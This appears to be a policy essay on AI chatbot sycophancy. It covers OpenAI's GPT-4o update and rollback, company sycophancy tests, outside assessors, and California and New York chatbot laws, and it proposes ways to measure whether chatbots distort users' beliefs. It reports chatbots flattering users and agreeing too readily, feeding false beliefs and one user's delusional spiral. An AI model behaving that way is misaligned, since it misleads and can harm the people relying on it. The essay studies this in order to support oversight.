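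Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial comparing versions liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether people like a model is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, since people tend to enjoy it.

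The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, none of whom had to do anything to get the fix. A California legislative analysis of another chatbot bill, AB 1064, cites the episode among its evidence of risk.

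The rollback restored a version that was less sycophantic but still agreed too readily, and Brooks's three-week spiral began afterward, in May. The rollback also could not undo anything that users had come to believe over those few days. OpenAI's accounts describe how the model behaved and how users rated it, so they don't show how many people's beliefs had changed or whether those beliefs later recovered.

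### What companies now test and publish

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from such a test. It also reported that, in a preliminary measurement from real use, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users than the latest GPT-4o. Anthropic's study of personal guidance also measured sycophancy in real use.

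These figures are more informative than a test on invented prompts, but they still count replies. A falling rate would not show whether the remaining sycophancy was concentrated among a few people in long conversations, or whether anyone's beliefs had become more accurate. DelusionEval, by Moore and colleagues, also scores replies. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania comes closer to measuring users' beliefs, but it does not cover ordinary false beliefs.

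Companies also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its description, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what a person values. These values could conflict in cases of sycophancy. A user who asks for reasons to distrust a vaccine has given a clear instruction, but honesty may require the model to mention the reassuring studies too. Outsiders can use the document to judge whether a model behaves as its developer intended, but it contains no data on how the model affects users.

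Outside assessors could supply some of that data. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Whether assessors can examine effects on beliefs will depend on the scope of their access, because a model's weights and safety tests contain no record of what users thought before and after a conversation.

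### What population monitoring would need

Monitoring would start with an agreed measure. The opposite-leanings test measures how a chatbot selects facts, but not what users believe. To measure beliefs, a company could invite a random sample of users to rate their confidence in several claims that are well established as true or false, then ask again some weeks later. The results should include how many people became very sure of a falsehood, as well as the average change in confidence.

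SB 1119 does not require this. It requires companies to evaluate "covered harms", which include foreseeable physical or financial harm and severe psychological harm. A false belief about vaccines would count only if it led to a covered harm.

Companies already release new versions to some users first, which is a good way to find out whether a version causes belief distortion. If one user in 1,000 became certain of a falsehood with the old version and two in 1,000 with the new one, a randomised comparison would need about 23,500 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 15 times as many people as in the eight-week persuasion study, but fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. The trial that led OpenAI to launch its update could have included survey questions about users' beliefs. People in a delusional spiral may be the least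 likely to answer a survey, so researchers would also need to compare who dropped out of each group.

Companies should also report the number of users or conversations behind any count. SB 243 requires them to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users or conversations they had. If referrals doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 while users grew from 10 million to 40 million, referrals per user would have halved. A higher rate could mean either that more users were in distress or that the company had become better at noticing them. For sycophancy, reports should give rates per user as well as per conversation, because a few people may account for many of the long conversations.

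Independent researchers need access to the underlying data, but the most useful data is the hardest to share. Moore and colleagues released anonymised excerpts of up to 20 messages but withheld the longer histories because they could not reliably remove identifying details. Lawmakers could give researchers who study conversation records access similar to that of auditors under SB 1119. A company must give those auditors the documents they need, but it can restrict copying and require them to work on its premises.

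Incident reports can reveal a new problem before anyone has designed a test for it. From July 2027, California companies that allow child users must let outsiders report child-safety incidents to them, and the state attorney general must open a public complaints channel by January 2028. New York's attorney general must also run a website for complaints. These reports cannot show how common a problem is. They also help only if someone acts on them, as Brooks found when he wrote to OpenAI's support team.

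Someone must therefore have both the information and the power to order a change quickly. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation, but the law gives that office no regular data on how chatbots behave. California's attorney general will receive audit summaries but can obtain full reports only for cause. The first audits of existing chatbots are not due until 2029, most later ones will be two years apart, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This schedule is slow compared with the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released and withdrew within a week.

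California requires a new risk assessment before a "substantial modification", an update that materially changes how a chatbot functions or performs. The company is the first to judge whether an update qualifies, and a change in personality might not seem to. Regulators could remove this doubt by requiring a short sycophancy test before every public update.

### Objections and replies

A ban on sycophancy restricts what a chatbot may say, which raises a free speech question in the United States. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Other courts may disagree. A vague ban could also lead companies to remove harmless encouragement. A duty to test and report interferes less with content, but it can also be challenged. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California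 law that required social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Reporting rules would be easier to defend if they required companies to disclose measurements but not opinions.

Critics may also ask who decides what is true. The opposite-leanings test avoids much of this problem because testers need only check whether people who ask the same question get the same facts, without ruling on issues such as abortion or gun control. But detecting a slant that is the same for everyone requires an independent list of evidence. Regulators could reserve that check for subjects with established methods for reviewing evidence, such as the safety of medicines, and publish the list so that others could dispute it.

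Monitoring people's beliefs also threatens their privacy, but studying a sample of volunteers would provide most of the necessary information without profiling every user. SB 243 already bars companies from including personal information in their annual reports. Rules that apply only to minors reduce privacy too, because companies must check the ages of adults who want the unrestricted version. A rule for all users would avoid those checks.

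Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, object both to uniform restrictions and to rules for listed groups. Lists always leave someone out, and a person can become vulnerable within months, after a divorce or a diagnosis. They argue that uniform limits on warmth take support away from isolated people and drive some of them to ungoverned models. They propose adjusting a chatbot's behaviour to the situation a conversation reveals, and treating membership of a group, such as minors, as only one consideration.

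Their objection is weaker for selective evidence, because a chatbot can report facts fairly and still be warm. Whether the harm from users moving elsewhere would outweigh a rule's benefits depends on how many leave. If a rule halved the risk for users who stayed and the risk doubled for those who left, total harm would rise only if more than a third left. Since people in the experiments preferred sycophantic assistants, regulators should measure how many users leave instead of assuming that few will.

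The evidence for strict rules is still weak. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, ordinary chatbots brought people's choices closer together. The main experiments on sycophancy tested adults, while the new laws protect children. Legislators can reasonably act before they have proof when a child could die, but these results justify a duty to measure more easily than a ban on an undefined kind of agreement. Measurement would also show whether the bans work. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers who want to know what it changes need to record before then how chatbots treat minors and what those minors believe.
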